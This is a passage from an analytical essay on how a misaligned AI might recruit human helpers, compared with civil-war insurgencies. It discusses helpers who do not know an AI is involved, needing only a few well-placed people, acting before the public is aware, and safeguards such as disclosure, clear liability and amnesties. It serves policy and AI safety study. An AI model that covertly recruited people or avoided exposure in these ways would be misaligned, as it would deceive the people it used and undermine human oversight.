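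The movement to keep GPT-4o is a much milder case. Wu found that posting rose quickly after OpenAI announced the model's retirement, peaked around the day it disappeared, and then declined gradually. Some users may have hoped for another reversal like the one in August, and others may have been grieving. If Wood's distinction applies, users who protested from defiance should have continued longer than those who had enjoyed the earlier success, but nobody has compared the two groups. Posting is also far less risky than carrying food to guerrillas.

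### Where the comparison with civil war fails

People who help a rebel group usually know it. Someone helping a misaligned AI may think they are working for an ordinary company, a charity or a person they met online. Their motives would then explain why they took a job or trusted a friend, but not why they sided with the AI, because they did not know there was a conflict. No theory of why people join sides in civil wars was designed to explain unwitting help.

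An AI may also need far fewer people than an army does. In Karnofsky's scenario, millions of AI copies would do the planning, research and other work that a rebel movement needs members to do. The Vietcong wanted one or two secret collaborators in a hamlet, but an AI might want only a few in a whole country. If so, what a few well-placed people want would matter more than what most people want.

Some of the reassuring lessons of civil wars apply less well to a misaligned AI. Many rebellions fail to grow because most people are reluctant to take risks for a cause, but that reluctance would not stop an AI that needed only a few helpers. Public outrage might not stop it either, if the important events happened before the public knew about them. The comparison with civil wars is more useful if a takeover is slow and visible, if AIs depend on human workers for a long time, or if governments and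 armies divide between rival AIs.

### Exposure and safeguards

Each additional helper might become suspicious and tell someone. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is about 10 percent with 10 helpers, 63 percent with 100 and over 99 percent with 500. A plan that needed many people would probably not stay secret, so safeguards that forced an AI to rely on more people would be valuable. In practice the chances would not be independent, since helpers who never met and never saw the whole plan might all miss the same thing.

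People can report an AI only if they know one is involved. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists workers' informed consent to AI clients among the unresolved problems of websites where agents hire people. It also argues that these websites need screening that can recognise a dangerous combination of tasks even when each one looks harmless, and ways to verify work without intrusive surveillance of the workers. Clear disclosure would not deter everyone, but it would let some people who would otherwise help an AI unknowingly choose whether to help.

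It is also unclear who is responsible when an AI gives illegal or dangerous instructions. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) argues that the law is not ready for AIs that hire people. It cites a 1986 book in which the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company that gradually replaced its workers and managers with machines and bought back its own shares until it had no owners. He argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this and that outsiders would hardly notice. Requiring an identifiable person to be responsible for every AI agent that hires people would make such a company harder to hide.

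Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's MI5, said in October 2025 that his service needed to examine potential future risks from AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", according to the House of Lords Library. He added that he was not forecasting the plot of a Hollywood film.

In the calculation above, a heavier penalty discourages people from helping the AI, but it has little effect on those who think the AI is almost certain to win. It may also trap people who have already helped without understanding what they were doing. Lenient treatment for those who come forward early would give them a way out, much as amnesties did for some insurgents in Malaya. This leniency would work best if people could report a suspicion without first proving that an AI was involved.

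Companies could also make the withdrawal of a model less painful. Lai suggests archives, optional access to older models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. Continued access wouldn't work if a company withdrew a model because it was dangerous, but the company might still be able to provide an archive of old conversations. Explaining the danger clearly might also persuade some users who would otherwise see the withdrawal as an arbitrary use of power.

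Indiscriminate violence has often driven people towards rebels, which suggests that governments should also avoid treating everyone who is fond of a chatbot or cares about AI welfare as a likely traitor. An AI could not necessarily protect people who were wrongly accused, so fear alone might not drive them to its side. But the suspicion would give harmless people a grievance and make them less willing to report what they knew.
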